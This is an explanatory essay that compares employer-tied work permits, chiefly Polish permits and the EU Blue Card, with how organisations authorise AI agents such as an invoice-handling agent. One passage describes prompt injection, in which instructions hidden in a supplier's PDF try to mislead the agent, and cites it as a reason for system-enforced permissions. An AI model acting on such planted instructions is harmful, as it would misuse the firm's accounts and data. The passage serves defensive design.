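# Work permits tied to an employer, role and place as a model for authorising AI agents

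## What tied work permits and AI agent permissions have in common

A tied work permit lets a foreigner work in a country only for a named employer, in a named job and sometimes at a named place. It usually runs for a fixed term, and the state can revoke it early. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a task by taking actions in other systems, such as sending messages, changing records or making payments. An organisation that uses an agent also has to decide what to permit. It might give the agent access to one mailbox but not another, or let it draft a payment but not send it. The state and the organisation each let in a party whose conduct nobody can fully foresee, and reduce the risk by limiting what that party may do and for whom.

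### Why states tie workers to employers

Most labour immigration programmes in rich countries are temporary and confine the migrant to the employer on the permit, according to the migration scholar Martin Ruhs, who wrote *The Price of Rights* (2013). The Government of Canada's *International Scan of Work Permit Types (Closed vs. Open)* (2024) lists such "closed" permits in the United States, France, Italy and South Africa, among others. Its opening line makes an exception of the United Kingdom, but its details classify the British skilled worker visa as closed.

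The tie to an employer follows from how states decide whom to admit. The International Organization for Migration (IOM), a United Nations agency, explains the usual sequence in *Admitting migrant workers through supply and demand*. An employer advertises a vacancy and must show that no local worker can fill it, which is called a labour market test. The temporary permit that follows typically covers only that employer and that contract period, and a worker who wants to change employer needs a new application and a new test. Without the tie, the test would protect local workers only until the migrant arrived. A welder admitted because a shipyard had proved a shortage could then leave for a job that local workers wanted.

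A tied permit also gives the state a record of who is in the country and why. British employers need a licence from the Home Office, the interior ministry, to sponsor foreign workers. Its manual for inspecting sponsors, *Points based system sponsor compliance visits* (2023), gives two principles for the system: those who benefit most directly from migration must help to prevent abuse, and the ministry must be sure that applicants are eligible to come. To keep the record accurate after a worker arrives, a sponsor must report a permitted change of role within ten working days, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's briefing *Stricter sponsor guidance updates in spring 2026* (2026). Failure to report, or a mismatch between the worker's certificate and the actual job, is a mandatory ground for revoking the employer's licence.

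That sanction makes the employer answerable. The Home Office's guidance for sponsors, *Workers and Temporary Workers*, calls sponsorship "a privilege not a right". *New requirements for licensed sponsors*, by the lawyers Christen and Dunne, quotes a further clause that lets the Home Office end a licence at any time. This gives the state leverage over the employer, which has an address, assets and a wish to hire again, and is easier to find than a worker who disappears.

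Israel took this logic a long way with its Binding Arrangement, which the legal scholar Maayan Niezna examines in *Paper chains* (2022). An employer promised to use the migrant worker only in the specified job and to ensure that the worker left the country afterwards. The employer could not hire a replacement until that had happened. Many employers therefore withheld passports, and workers who left an abusive employer lost their visas and faced deportation. Israel's Supreme Court rejected the arrangement in 2006, and one judge called it "a modern form of slavery", although forms of it survived in construction and care work. Niezna adds that another motive for tying workers is to spare employers from competing for staff, which keeps wages low.

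Canada's government defends closed permits by arguing that they guarantee migrants a job to live on, and it doubts that abolishing them would reduce abuse. But the guarantee does little for a worker who cannot refuse the job. The same power that makes the employer useful to the state as a guarantor also traps the worker. This objection concerns people, who have debts and families to support. The other half of the arrangement, making a known organisation answer for the conduct of a party the state cannot easily watch, applies more readily to software.

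### An agent that handles supplier invoices

There is no single agreed definition of an AI agent. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes AI agents as systems that can make decisions and act with limited human supervision to achieve complex goals. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 prominent products. To be included, a product had to work with little oversight, break a broad goal into steps, make changes in its environment beyond conversing with the user, and cope with vague instructions and new tasks.

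Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview* describes an office example, an agent that handles supplier invoices in the accounting software Business Central. The Payables Agent monitors one mailbox. When an email arrives with a PDF attached, the agent extracts the invoice details, looks for the supplier in the firm's records, suggests an account for each line and drafts a purchase invoice. If it cannot identify the supplier, it stops and asks a human supervisor, who may instruct it to create a new supplier record. That record starts out blocked, and nothing from the new supplier can go forward until a person lifts the block, usually after somebody has phoned the supplier's finance department.

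The agent moves through the pages of the accounting program, selects buttons and enters data as a human user would. The AI model determines each step from the context, rather than following an order fixed by a programmer. Even so, Staufer and colleagues would leave this agent out of their index, which excludes products confined to one domain. Its narrow scope makes it a good first case, because a permission for one job is easier to write for an agent that has only one job.

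Control of the invoice agent is split between a developer and an operator. The developer builds the model or the agent. Microsoft developed the Payables Agent, which runs on models from its Azure OpenAI Service. The operator, here the firm that receives the invoices, puts the agent to work and answers for it, as an employer does for a sponsored worker. The developer has no counterpart under a work permit. Staufer and colleagues, writing about a similar business product from the software company HubSpot, observe that the platform cannot anticipate every setting in which customers will use an agent and that the customer cannot inspect the underlying model. If a firm pays a supplier twice, the fault may lie in the model, in the developer's instructions, in the permissions the firm chose or with a supervisor who approved the draft without reading it.

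An AI agent's permissions rest on two separate checks. Authentication establishes who or what is making a request, and authorisation decides which actions that party may take. South, Marro and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* and add that an outside service should also be able to verify on whose behalf an agent acts. A migrant's passport provides authentication, and the work permit provides authorisation.

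The invoice agent has its own user identity in the accounting system, as Microsoft explains in its *FAQ for Payables Agent*, so the records distinguish its actions from those of the clerks. An administrator assigns the permission sets that define what it can read and modify. If the agent logged in with a clerk's password, the system would identify it as the clerk and let it do everything the clerk may do. According to NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, people now commonly give agents their passwords, which leaves nobody clearly accountable for the result. To use a service outside the firm, an agent can present an access token instead of a password. The token is a digital credential, usually short-lived, that shows what the agent may do.

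The agent also works by delegation, meaning that a person passes it some of their own authority. In Business Central, a task runs with only the permissions that both the agent and the user who schedules it hold. In an example from Microsoft's documentation, the agent cannot delete customer records, although the user can, because the agent itself lacks that permission. It also cannot read the list of stock items for that user, because the user isn't allowed to read it. When the agent pauses to ask for help, the task continues with the permissions of whoever answers, who may not be the person who started it, so what the agent may do can grow or shrink partway through the task.

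South and colleagues explain why telling an agent in plain language to leave certain records alone is weak protection. A traveller who gives an agent a credit card number and asks it to keep to a budget depends entirely on the model being reliable and on nobody attacking it. They would have the booking service store the card and enforce a spending limit. An invoice agent is exposed in the same way because it reads documents from strangers, and an attacker can hide instructions in the text of a PDF, a technique known as prompt injection. Even a misled model cannot open records outside its permission, because the accounting system enforces that limit.

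The agent can still do damage within its permission, for instance by drafting a plausible invoice for goods that never arrived. To guard against this, Microsoft requires a person to approve the agent's drafts before they enter the accounts. But Fisher and Galluzzo warn that people who face too many approval requests start to click "allow" by reflex. Microsoft also intends to make some review steps optional eventually, depending on how the customer configures the agent.

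Security engineers prefer to start from least privilege, the principle that a party should hold only the permissions its task needs. Booth and colleagues asked the public how to apply this principle to an agent when nobody can fully predict in advance which actions it will need to take, and how to revoke its credentials. Their project is collecting comments on a rolling basis, according to the page *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* of the NIST centre that runs it. An employer applying for a tied permit has an easier task because, although "welder" is a rough job description, a ministry, a shipyard and a welder will mostly agree on what it includes.

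### Harari's AI immigrants

The best-known comparison of AI to migrants comes from a speech the historian Yuval Noah Harari gave at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 20 January 2026, reported in The Christian Post's *Historian Yuval Harari warns AI will take over religion, law and jobs* (2026). Harari said that every country would soon face a new immigration crisis. The immigrants would be millions of AI systems, travelling at the speed of light "without any need of visas", according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026). They would bring benefits such as AI doctors and teachers. But opponents of immigration fear that newcomers will take jobs, change the culture and be politically disloyal. Harari doubted that this was true of all human immigrants, but said it would definitely be true of AI systems, which would probably be loyal to a company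 or government in the United States or China.

Harari then asked the leaders present whether their countries would recognise AI systems as legal persons, able to own property, file lawsuits and enjoy freedom of speech. Many countries already recognise companies as legal persons, New Zealand has recognised rivers, and India has recognised certain gods. Harari argued that human executives or trustees make the decisions in all those cases, whereas an AI system could soon run a bank account or a corporation without them. A country that refused recognition would still have to decide whether to admit corporations run by AI systems that another country had recognised as legal persons.

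Legal personhood is a status, while a tied permit only sets out what a party may do once someone has let it in. A party can have either without the other. A British company is a legal person but still needs a licence to sponsor a foreign worker. The invoice agent has detailed permissions without being a legal person. A government could therefore reject personhood for AI and still have to decide which agents may move money or prescribe medicine.

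Harari's worry about loyalty is relevant to permissions, though in a plainer form. A firm in Warsaw may operate an invoice agent, while a company in California built the agent's model and can change it. A permission that names only the Warsaw firm omits the California company.

### Seven questions for any permission

The table uses seven questions to compare how tied work permits and AI agent permissions work. The middle column gives the general pattern of tied permits, with British sponsorship as the example for revocation, and the right-hand column draws on Microsoft's documentation.

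| Question | Typical tied work permit | Invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who applies? | The employer, or the worker once the employer has shown a need | No outside application; the firm's administrator sets the agent up |
| Whom does the permission name? | A worker and an employer | The agent's own user account |
| What does it cover? | One job | The data and pages in its permission sets |
| Where is it valid? | The issuing country, sometimes only a named place | The companies in the accounting system for which the agent has permissions |
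| How long does it last? | A fixed term, often the length of the contract | No stated term |
| Who can end it, and how fast? | The state; the Home Office can end a sponsor's licence at any time | An administrator, at any time; users can also stop single tasks |
| Who is punished for a breach? | The employer may lose its licence, and the worker the right to stay | Nobody; the system refuses the action |

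An administrator can switch off the invoice agent at once, without the hearing or travel home that ending a work permit can involve. The work permit is stricter on duration, because its expiry date forces someone to review the case, while a software setting can remain after everyone has forgotten why it was added.

The answers on punishment differ because employers and workers can break the terms of a work permit, so it needs inspectors and penalties. The accounting system blocks a forbidden action before it happens, so it has little need for penalties. But it blocks only what the administrator thought to forbid, and the administrator works for the firm that profits from the agent. No outside authority has to approve the permissions the firm grants, or can withdraw them if the firm grants too much. A public office has that power over tied work permits. In Poland, for example, a provincial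 governor issues the permit to the employer.

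## The Polish work permit

An employer in Poland usually needs a work permit from the governor of its province, the *wojewoda*, to hire someone from outside the European Union. The Sejm, the lower house of the Polish parliament, sets the rules in its *Ustawa o warunkach dopuszczalności powierzania pracy cudzoziemcom na terytorium Rzeczypospolitej Polskiej* (2025), an Act of 20 March 2025 on the conditions for giving work to foreigners. The Act took effect on 1 June 2025, and the Sejm's register already lists four acts amending it.

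The explanatory memorandum to the bill, the Sejm's *Uzasadnienie*, sets out the government's reasons. Some firms were applying for permits without intending to employ anyone. They supplied foreigners with a document that justified a stay in Poland, usually for a high price, and this trade had grown large. The government wanted better tools to combat it, faster decisions and a fully online procedure.

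The reform also abolished the labour market test, one of the usual reasons for tying a worker to an employer. By 2021 the test covered only about 10 per cent of the foreigners hired through permits or through declarations, a simpler registration for citizens of certain countries, and unemployment was low. Permits are still tied to the employer, and each application concerns one named foreigner, in one job, on stated conditions. The tie now helps officials hold the employer to a wage that does not undercut local staff, and it lets inspectors know which firm is responsible for the arrangement.

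### What the employer applies for

Only the employer can apply (Article 8). The governor considers only applications made through the government's online system. The fee may not exceed one month's minimum wage. If an application fails, the employer gets the fee back only if a quota was the reason.

Article 12 makes the employer the only party to proceedings in which the governor decides whether to grant or revoke a permit. The worker therefore has no standing to argue or appeal, although the decision determines whether they can keep their job. The Sejm memorandum defends this by saying that most of the conditions concern the employer, such as the pay it offers, its past penalties and its conduct during inspections. The employer must keep the worker informed and pass on the decision, which the worker can also read by opening an online account. The same arrangement would be easier to defend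 for an AI agent because it has no livelihood to lose.

Under Article 3, a worker with a permit still needs a visa or another legal basis for staying in Poland, and the employer must check that document before work begins. The governor checks that the pay meets the minimum wage and matches what comparable workers earn, and that the job is at least quarter-time. The government added the quarter-time rule because some employers had obtained permits for a few hours a week, employed people full-time and paid them for the extra hours without declaring it.

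The employer has to give more details in the application than the governor puts on the permit.

| Detail | In the application (Article 9) | On the permit (Article 32) |
|---|---|---|
| Employer's name and address | Yes | Yes |
| Worker's identity | Yes | Yes |
| Position or type of work | Yes | Yes |
| Working time | Yes | Yes |
| Lowest pay | Yes | Yes |
| Type of contract | Yes | Yes |
| Dates | Yes | Yes |
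| Official occupation category | Yes | No |
| Main duties | Yes | No |
| Place of work | Yes | No |

The permit gives a job title, such as "warehouse worker", but only the application describes the duties. An inspector who suspects that a firm has changed the job can look up the application, whereas a computer checking an access token can use only the token.

A permit lasts at most three years (Article 15). The limit is one year if the employer has been in business for less than a year, or if the job takes up no more than half of full-time hours or 20 hours a week (Article 34). The shorter term means that a new firm comes up for review sooner. If the employer applies for another permit for the same job before the old one runs out, the worker may continue under the old conditions until the decision on the new permit is final (Article 21).

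### Why the permit does not fix the place of work

The address on a standard Polish work permit is the employer's registered or home address, so it does not confine the worker to a particular workplace. For example, a construction company with its office in Warsaw may have all its building sites elsewhere.

The place of work still affects whether the governor grants the permit. Article 31 allows the head of a county, the *starosta*, to close certain occupations to new permits when the local labour market is weak. The county labour office must request the closure, a local advisory council must support it, and the governor must approve it. The governor checks each application against the list of closed occupations for the county where the foreigner will mainly work. If the job has no main location, as with some travelling work, the governor uses the list for the employer's county.

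Once the governor has granted the permit, moving the worker to another workplace does not in itself breach it. The Act prohibits giving a foreigner work on conditions other than those in the permit, and the place of work isn't one of them. A move could still lead to revocation, since the governor must revoke a permit if the circumstances behind the decision have changed (Article 22). If an employer named a warehouse in one county and then moved the worker to a county that had closed the occupation, a governor could argue that this ground applied, though the Act does not settle whether it would.

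Polish law does require employers to report the workplace of some foreigners who need no permit. An employer who hires a person with temporary protection, the status many Ukrainian refugees hold, must notify the county labour office within seven days and state where the person will work. The employer does not have to send a new notice if the workplace later changes, but must do so if the position changes or the pay is cut (Article 5a).

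The United States treats the workplace more strictly under the H-1B, its visa for specialised professional jobs. The employer first files a labor condition application with the Department of Labor, promising a wage in line with local pay. In *Matter of Simeio Solutions* (2015), the appeals office of the US immigration service ruled that moving the worker to a new worksite outside the area the application covers is a material change, which requires the employer to file an amended or new petition. A move within the same metropolitan area generally needs no amendment.

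The American rule follows from its wage test, because a salary that is fair in a small town may undercut workers in San Francisco. The Polish permit fixes a minimum amount in zlotys, which stays the same wherever the employer sends the worker, although Polish officials also compare a foreigner's pay with local wages.

The same choice arises with software. A hospital might ask where a supplier's AI agent will process patient records, and grant access because it approves of the location. Unless the permission restricts the location, the supplier can later move the processing elsewhere without exceeding that permission.

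### How far the job may change

If every small change invalidated a permit, the governors' offices would be overwhelmed. Article 18 therefore lets an employer rename a position without a new permit as long as the duties stay the same. The permit also remains valid if the employer changes its name, address or legal form, or if another employer takes over the business. After a takeover, the worker has an employer the governor never assessed. In each case the employer must notify the governor within seven days.

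Article 33 goes further and lets the employer give the worker a different job for up to 30 days in a calendar year. The employer must notify the governor beforehand but does not have to wait for approval, and the permit's other conditions, including the minimum pay, continue to apply. An operator of AI agents could use a similar rule for occasional tasks outside an agent's usual job. Each extension would be short, with a fixed limit, and would leave a record and end automatically.

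Some permanent changes need no new permit either. The employer may increase the worker's hours up to full-time if the pay rises in proportion. Since 8 July 2026 it may also replace a civil-law contract, which gives the worker less protection, with an employment contract. Both changes favour the worker, so there is little reason to make the employer ask first. As an exception, the Act lets employers in financial difficulty worsen conditions through procedures in the Labour Code.

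The rules are much stricter about who directs the work. Under Article 13 the governor must refuse a permit if the foreigner would in fact work for a third party, unless the applicant is a lawful temporary work agency. When an agency applies, the permit also names the firm that will use the worker. According to the Sejm memorandum, companies had been supplying foreigners to one another while claiming to sell services. Inspectors could not tell who was responsible for the workers, many of whom spoke no Polish and were easy to exploit.

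Supplying workers can be hard to distinguish from selling a service. Polish firms use the term process outsourcing when a contractor takes over a whole task, such as packing a client's goods, and does it with its own staff. Infor, a Polish legal publisher, has published questions about the new rules that describe offices demanding proof that such contractors are registered as employment agencies and threatening to refuse the permit without it. *Urzędnicy przykręcili firmom kurek z pracownikami. Na zatrudnienie cudzoziemca czeka się miesiącami* (Królak, 2026), a report in the business daily Puls Biznesu, describes process outsourcing as effectively blacklisted.

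An accounting firm that ran its invoice agent inside a client's system would raise the same difficulty. If the permission named only the firm, nobody could tell from it that the client was giving the instructions. A simple remedy is to name both the firm and the client, as the Polish rule for agencies does.

### Notices and revocation

Articles 19 and 20 require the employer to tell the governor, within seven days, when a permit is no longer serving its purpose. This applies if the worker has not started within two months of the permit's first day, has stopped work for more than two months, or has left the job more than two months before the permit expires. The old law set the limit at three months. The government decided against a limit shorter than two months because a governor might then revoke a permit before the worker had obtained a visa and reached Poland.

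A system administrator could apply the same rule to the invoice agent's open-ended permissions with little extra work, because the accounting system already records what the agent does.

Under Article 22 the governor must revoke a permit when any of the listed grounds applies. Several concern the employer, such as lying in the application, closing the business that justified the job, or failing to pay wages. Others concern the worker, such as losing the qualifications for a regulated profession or appearing on the state's list of undesirable foreigners. Two broad grounds are that the circumstances behind the decision have changed and that the reason for the permit no longer exists.

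A notice that the worker has not started or has stopped work is itself a ground for revoking the permit. The employer can prevent revocation by explaining the delay and declaring that it will use the permit as intended. Without this exception, employers would have a good reason not to give notice, because they would expect to lose the permit automatically.

The employer can appeal a revocation to the labour minister. The governor informs the Border Guard only after the decision is final, and only if the worker is in Poland (Article 23). Article 25 suspends the worker's duty to work while they have no right to do so. According to the memorandum, the employer's duty to pay wages also stops. Either side may seek compensation if a lack of due care led to the revocation, unless the contract or a special rule provides otherwise.

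### Who answers for a breach

Article 2 of the Act has separate definitions for an employer that gives work illegally and a foreigner who works illegally. Both apply when the foreigner has no right to stay or lacks a required permit. Only the employer's definition also covers giving the foreigner a different position, or different conditions, from those in the permit.

The worker still faces some legal risk. A foreigner works illegally without an "appropriate" permit, and Article 3 lets a permit holder work in accordance with the permit. A court could decide that a warehouse worker's permit is not appropriate for someone who now drives a lorry. The case is different if the employer pays less than the permit states, because the worker still holds a permit for that job and only the employer has departed from it.

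Article 84 sets fines of 3,000 to 50,000 zlotys (roughly €700 to €12,000) for employers that give foreigners work illegally, with a minimum of 3,000 zlotys for each foreigner. For 17 workers the minimum is 51,000 zlotys, which exceeds the maximum, and the article has no rule for which limit prevails. A foreigner who works illegally faces a fine of at least 1,000 zlotys.

The fines are higher for people who profit from a foreigner's weak position. Anyone who tricks a foreigner into illegal work, or demands money for obtaining a permit, faces a fine of 6,000 to 50,000 zlotys. A firm that uses a foreigner supplied by a company other than an employment agency faces a fine of at least 6,000 zlotys. By comparison, the minimum fine for failing to notify the governor that a worker never started is 500 zlotys.

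According to the Sejm memorandum, fines went up because employers had been treating them as a cost of doing business. A convicted employer can also be refused future permits. Article 13 extends this sanction to companies run by a person whom a court has punished for acting on behalf of another firm, so that the person cannot set up a new company and apply again. Losing the right to obtain further permissions might likewise deter an operator with thousands of AI agents more than a fine would.

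### How officials look for sham employers

A sham employer can submit an application that looks normal. It falsely claims that a job exists, and the governor has to decide before the job is due to begin. Article 13 therefore lets the governor consider the firm's record across all its applications when deciding whether the firm exists to help foreigners enter Poland.

One indicator is the number of notices a firm has filed about workers who never started, divided by the number of permits it has received. A firm with 200 permits and 150 such notices has a ratio of 75 per cent, which suggests that most of its permits have served some purpose other than work. Officials can also compare the number of applications with the size of the firm's workforce, and check how many of its foreign workers obtained visas and how many it registered for social insurance.

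The Act sets no threshold for any of these ratios, and the memorandum instructs officials to judge each case individually. This is sensible because a ratio based on only a few permits can be misleading. A bakery with two permits has a ratio of 50 per cent if a consulate refuses one of its workers a visa.

Another weakness of the ratio of notices to permits is that it relies on employers' own reports, so an honest firm that files every notice can look worse than a dishonest one that files none. Social insurance records are more reliable because another institution holds them.

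In the memorandum's main example, a company registered about 94,000 declarations between 2018 and 2020, but only 9,000 foreigners appeared in the social insurance system. The company belonged to a group that reported that foreigners had not started work. Inspectors found them working at a related company, where they had supposedly bought shares that obliged them to provide services. These notices were therefore part of the deception, and the insurance records helped to show its scale. The case involved declarations, but the Act provides the same kinds of check for permits.

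The offices that examine these records have struggled with the volume. Governors issued 66,000 permits in 2015 and 504,172 in 2021, according to the memorandum. NIK, Poland's state audit office, examined the governor's office in Poznań under the old law and found that the average load per official handling permit applications had risen from 208 cases to 918. The office had increased the staff of its department for foreigners from 178.5 to 214 posts over the period, but this was not enough to meet the deadlines. Any public body that licensed AI agents one by one would face the same problem, probably on a larger scale, because an operator can create agents faster than it can recruit workers.

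The number of permits has since fallen. Governors issued 173,482 in the first half of 2024. In 2025, citizens of ten wealthy countries received 2,254 permits, about 1 per cent of the total, according to labour ministry data cited in an impact assessment on the website of ZPP, the association of Polish counties. That implies very roughly 225,000 permits for the year. In the province around Warsaw, the number fell for the fifth year in a row, to 49,000, according to Statistics Poland's *Foreigners on the Masovian labour market in 2025* (2026). The interior ministry reported a 50 per cent drop for the first half of 2026, according to *Zezwolenia na pracę dla cudzoziemców. Duża zmiana w 2026 r* (2026) on the news site Interia Biznes.

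The government credits its own controls in gov.pl's *Eight times fewer visas to Poland for foreign nationals*, where it claims to have ended the abuses and to grant permits only to foreigners who bring tangible benefits to the economy and pose no security threat. But Królak describes employers who badly need workers and wait months for decisions from offices that far exceed their legal deadlines. A fall in permits may mean that officials are stopping more sham employers, delaying genuine ones, or both.

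The figures for punishment are smaller. The fund that receives the fines recorded 1,895 payments in 2023, an average of five or six for each county labour office. This total counts only fines that the courts had collected, and it does not show how often governors revoked permits or how many inspections led to no penalty.

### A warehouse worker's permit from start to finish

Suppose a logistics firm in Warsaw, in business for six years, wants to hire Ana, a warehouse worker from the Philippines. The application says she will unload deliveries, store goods and record stock at a warehouse outside the city. The governor confirms that the county has not closed the occupation to foreign workers, that the firm is up to date with its taxes and insurance contributions, and that Ana's pay will be comparable to that of similar workers.

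The permit names the firm and Ana and gives her position as warehouse worker. It specifies full-time work under an employment contract for at least 5,400 zlotys a month, from 1 March 2026 to 28 February 2029. The firm sends the permit to Ana, who uses it to get a visa. Before her first day, the firm sends the governor a copy of her contract.

In April the firm changes her title to "logistics assistant". Her duties stay the same, so it notifies the governor within seven days and the permit remains valid. In May it moves her to another warehouse 100 kilometres away. The permit does not mention a place of work, and the new county has not closed her occupation, so she can continue.

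In June the firm's packaging plant is short of staff. The firm notifies the governor and has Ana operate a packing machine for 20 days, then does the same for another 10 days in September. She has now used the year's full allowance of 30 days.

In October the firm closes both warehouses and puts Ana on the packing machine permanently. The firm should have applied for a new permit well before then. A worker may continue working while an application is pending, but only in the same position or type of work, so Ana would have had to stay in a warehouse job until the new permit arrived. A firm facing a wait of several months would be tempted to move her without one.

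From the first day in October the firm is giving Ana work illegally and risks a fine of 3,000 to 50,000 zlotys. Ana herself faces a fine of at least 1,000 zlotys if a court decides that her permit was not appropriate for the new job. If the firm had assured her that the permit covered the machine, it could face the higher fine for tricking a foreigner into illegal work. But the court could punish the firm for that offence only if it first found that Ana had worked illegally.

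Labour inspectors discover the change and inform the governor, who starts proceedings to revoke the permit because the warehouse job no longer exists. The firm can respond and later appeal to the minister. Ana can do neither, although she did what her employer told her to. When the decision becomes final, the governor informs the Border Guard, and other laws determine whether she may stay in Poland.

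Ana may have a claim for compensation if the firm's carelessness led to the revocation. To work under a Polish permit again, she needs an employer to apply for a new one, since she cannot apply herself or use the old permit at another firm. The EU Blue Card, a permit for highly qualified workers, loosens this tie to the employer after twelve months.

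## The EU Blue Card and the evidence on tying workers to one employer

The EU Blue Card is a residence permit for highly qualified workers from outside the European Union. It grants both the right to stay and the right to work, which Poland's ordinary system splits between two documents. *Directive (EU) 2021/1883* sets the current rules. Member states must write a directive into their own law (transposition), and this one leaves them many choices. Denmark and Ireland do not take part.

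Member states granted 78,096 Blue Cards in 2024, according to Eurostat figures reported in The Sofia Globe's *Eurostat* (2025). Germany granted 72 per cent of them and Poland was second with 7 per cent, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus records zero EU Blue Cards as Germany dominates skilled migration* (2026). The card ties its holder only loosely to an employer, and the tie weakens after a year.

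### Who qualifies and how long the card lasts

An applicant needs a contract or binding job offer for at least six months, with a salary above a threshold that each state sets. The threshold must be between 1.0 and 1.6 times the country's average gross salary, according to the European Parliament's *EU Blue Card Directive* (2021), a summary of the text it adopted. States may set a lower threshold for recent graduates and for professions short of workers, but never below the average salary.

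The applicant must also have qualifications, usually a degree that takes at least three years. Managers and professionals in information technology can offer three years of relevant experience instead. For other occupations, states may choose to accept five years of experience.

The salary threshold gives local staff some of the protection that tying workers to one employer provides elsewhere. An employer that must pay a foreigner at least the national average has less opportunity to use them to undercut local staff, so the state has less reason to control who employs them.

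Under Article 9, EU states must set a standard validity period of at least 24 months for the Blue Card. If the contract is shorter, the card lasts for the length of the contract plus three months, up to the standard period. An engineer with a one-year contract therefore gets a card for at least 15 months and can use the last three to find another job.

### How a holder can lose the card

In Article 8 the European Union lists four grounds on which a state must withdraw a card or refuse to renew it:

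- the holder obtained it by fraud;
- the holder no longer has a contract for highly qualified work;
- the holder no longer has the required qualifications;
- the salary has fallen below the threshold.

A state may choose to act on a longer list of grounds, including a threat to public security, failure to report a change of job, and an employer's failure to pay taxes or respect labour rights.

Under the second mandatory ground alone, a holder would lose the card after any dismissal, so the same article allows up to three months of unemployment in total, or six months if the holder has had a card for at least two years. States may allow longer, and may also overlook a missing contract or a low salary for up to 12 months if it is caused by illness, disability or parental leave.

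The holder also gets some protection from the employer's mistakes. Before withdrawing a card because the employer broke its legal obligations, a state must warn the holder and allow at least three months to find other work. According to the directive's preamble, minor misconduct by the employer can never be the sole reason for withdrawal. The holder can challenge the decision in court, and keeps the same procedural rights in states where only the employer may apply. Ana, the warehouse worker in the Polish example, had neither the warning nor the right to appeal.

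A regulator that withdrew an operator's permission could set a grace period for the people who rely on the AI agent, since they might need time to replace it. The agent itself would not need three months to look for work.

### Changing employer and moving to another country

Article 15 sets the European Union's rules on when a Blue Card holder can change employer. During the first 12 months of employment, a state may require notice of a change and may check whether a local worker could fill the vacancy. It can suspend the move for up to 30 days while it checks, and can oppose it within that time. After 12 months, the state can require only notice, and the holder can start the new job without waiting for an answer.

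Suppose a software engineer from India takes a job in a country that uses all of these powers. If another firm makes her an offer in her eighth month, she may have to wait 30 days, and officials may refuse the change. If the offer comes in her fourteenth month, she sends a notice and starts work. The new job must still be highly qualified and pay more than the threshold, so the type of work she can do remains restricted after the limit on changing employer ends.

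States do not have to use these powers. Since January 2025, Sweden has let holders move to another highly skilled job without applying for a new card, according to The Local's *Why does Germany issue by far the most EU Blue Cards* (2025).

The European Union's earlier law, *Council Directive 2009/50/EC* (2009), which created the card, was stricter. It required holders to get written authorisation before any change of employer in the first two years. After that, a state could give holders the same access to highly qualified jobs as its own nationals. If it chose not to, holders had to report changes that affected the conditions for the card.

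A holder can also move to another member state after 12 months, under Article 21 of the EU rules. The second state makes its own decision, so the holder must apply there for a new card within a month of arriving, with a new job offer for at least six months at a salary that meets that state's threshold. The existing card speeds up the move, because the holder can enter with it and must be allowed to start work no later than 30 days after submitting a complete application. The holder can move again after six months.

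Shorter business visits need no new card, but states have been slow to put even this into practice. France wrote the rules on short stays into its labour code only in April 2026, according to *France Updates EU Blue Card Short-Term Mobility and Experience-Based Eligibility Rules* by the immigration law firm EIG Law. That was more than two years after the deadline.

### Why the EU loosened the tie

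According to its preamble, the 2021 directive was meant mainly to help the EU compete with other rich countries for skilled workers. The EU also hoped that movement between jobs and regions would ease shortages. Agreement was hard to reach, and Peers (2021), in *The revised Blue Card Directive*, pointed out that the EU had passed no new immigration or asylum law since 2016, apart from rules on visas and borders.

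It is too early to say whether the looser rules attract more people. States issued 12.3 per cent fewer cards in 2024, the first full year after the deadline for putting the revised directive into national law, and The Sofia Globe reports that Eurostat considers the revision the probable cause. Fewer cards need not mean fewer workers if, for example, holders can now change jobs without a new card. Eurostat also began collecting the figures under a new legal framework in 2024.

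The European Commission had until 18 November 2026 to report on how the directive is working, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2021/1883* (2021). The report did not appear to be public in early December.

A second reform, the 2024 revision of the EU's Single Permit Directive (2024/1233), reaches many more people. It requires states to let permit holders change employer. The single permit combines residence and work in one document for foreigners at all skill levels. More than 4.6 million people obtained one in 2024 (Delpero 2026, *EU launches legal action against 17 member states*), and about a third of those were first permits.

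States may attach three conditions to that right. They may require notice, check the labour market if they also do so for new applicants, and make the worker stay with the first employer for up to six months. The minimum stay is meant to prevent abuse, but a worker can leave earlier if the employer seriously breaches the terms of employment.

| | Blue Card, 2009 | Blue Card, 2021 | Single permit, 2024 |
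|---|---|---|---|
| Period in which the state may restrict a change of employer | First two years | First 12 months | The whole life of the permit |
| Strongest restriction | Written authorisation in advance | Labour market check | Labour market check, and up to six months with the first employer |
| Longest delay to a move | The deadline for deciding on a card | 30 days | 45 days, or 60 in exceptional cases |
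| After the period ends | Equal access to skilled jobs, or notice | Notice only | Does not apply |

Protecting workers was a more prominent reason for this reform. The European Commission's *Commission takes action to ensure complete and timely transposition of EU directives* presents the right to change employer as a safeguard against exploitation. According to *Precarity prevented or reinforced?*, the negotiators had argued about it at length, and the EU institutions' ambitions to make migrants less precarious were "mixed".

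The right does not apply to people who work on a visa, so it would not have helped Ana, who used her Polish permit to get a visa. The directive itself excludes seasonal workers and workers posted from another country.

Many states also missed the deadline of 21 May 2026 for writing the directive into national law. In July the Commission began legal action against 17 of the 25 states concerned, including Germany, France and Poland, and gave them two months to respond. Portugal's government had sent its bill to parliament nine days before the deadline, according to the law firm MLGTS, and parliament approved it in principle in June. Isabelle Barthès of IndustriALL, a federation of trade unions, told Delpero that the delays showed the law was not a priority for governments, and that dependence on employers leads to exploitation and abuse.

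### The United Arab Emirates experiment

The best evidence on how being tied to one employer affects workers comes from the United Arab Emirates, where migrants make up 96 per cent of the private workforce. *Worker Mobility in a Global Labor Market* (Naidu, Nyarko and Wang, 2015) studa reform that took effect there in January 2011. A later version appeared as *Monopsony Power in Migrant Labor Markets* (2016).

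Before the reform, a migrant typically signed a three-year contract with one employer. When it ended, the worker could renew it or ask for a "No-Objection Certificate", the employer's written consent to a move. Without either, the worker had to leave the country for at least six months. Some employers reportedly charged workers for the certificate. After the reform, workers no longer needed the certificate to change employers at the end of a contract, but they still needed it to change earlier.

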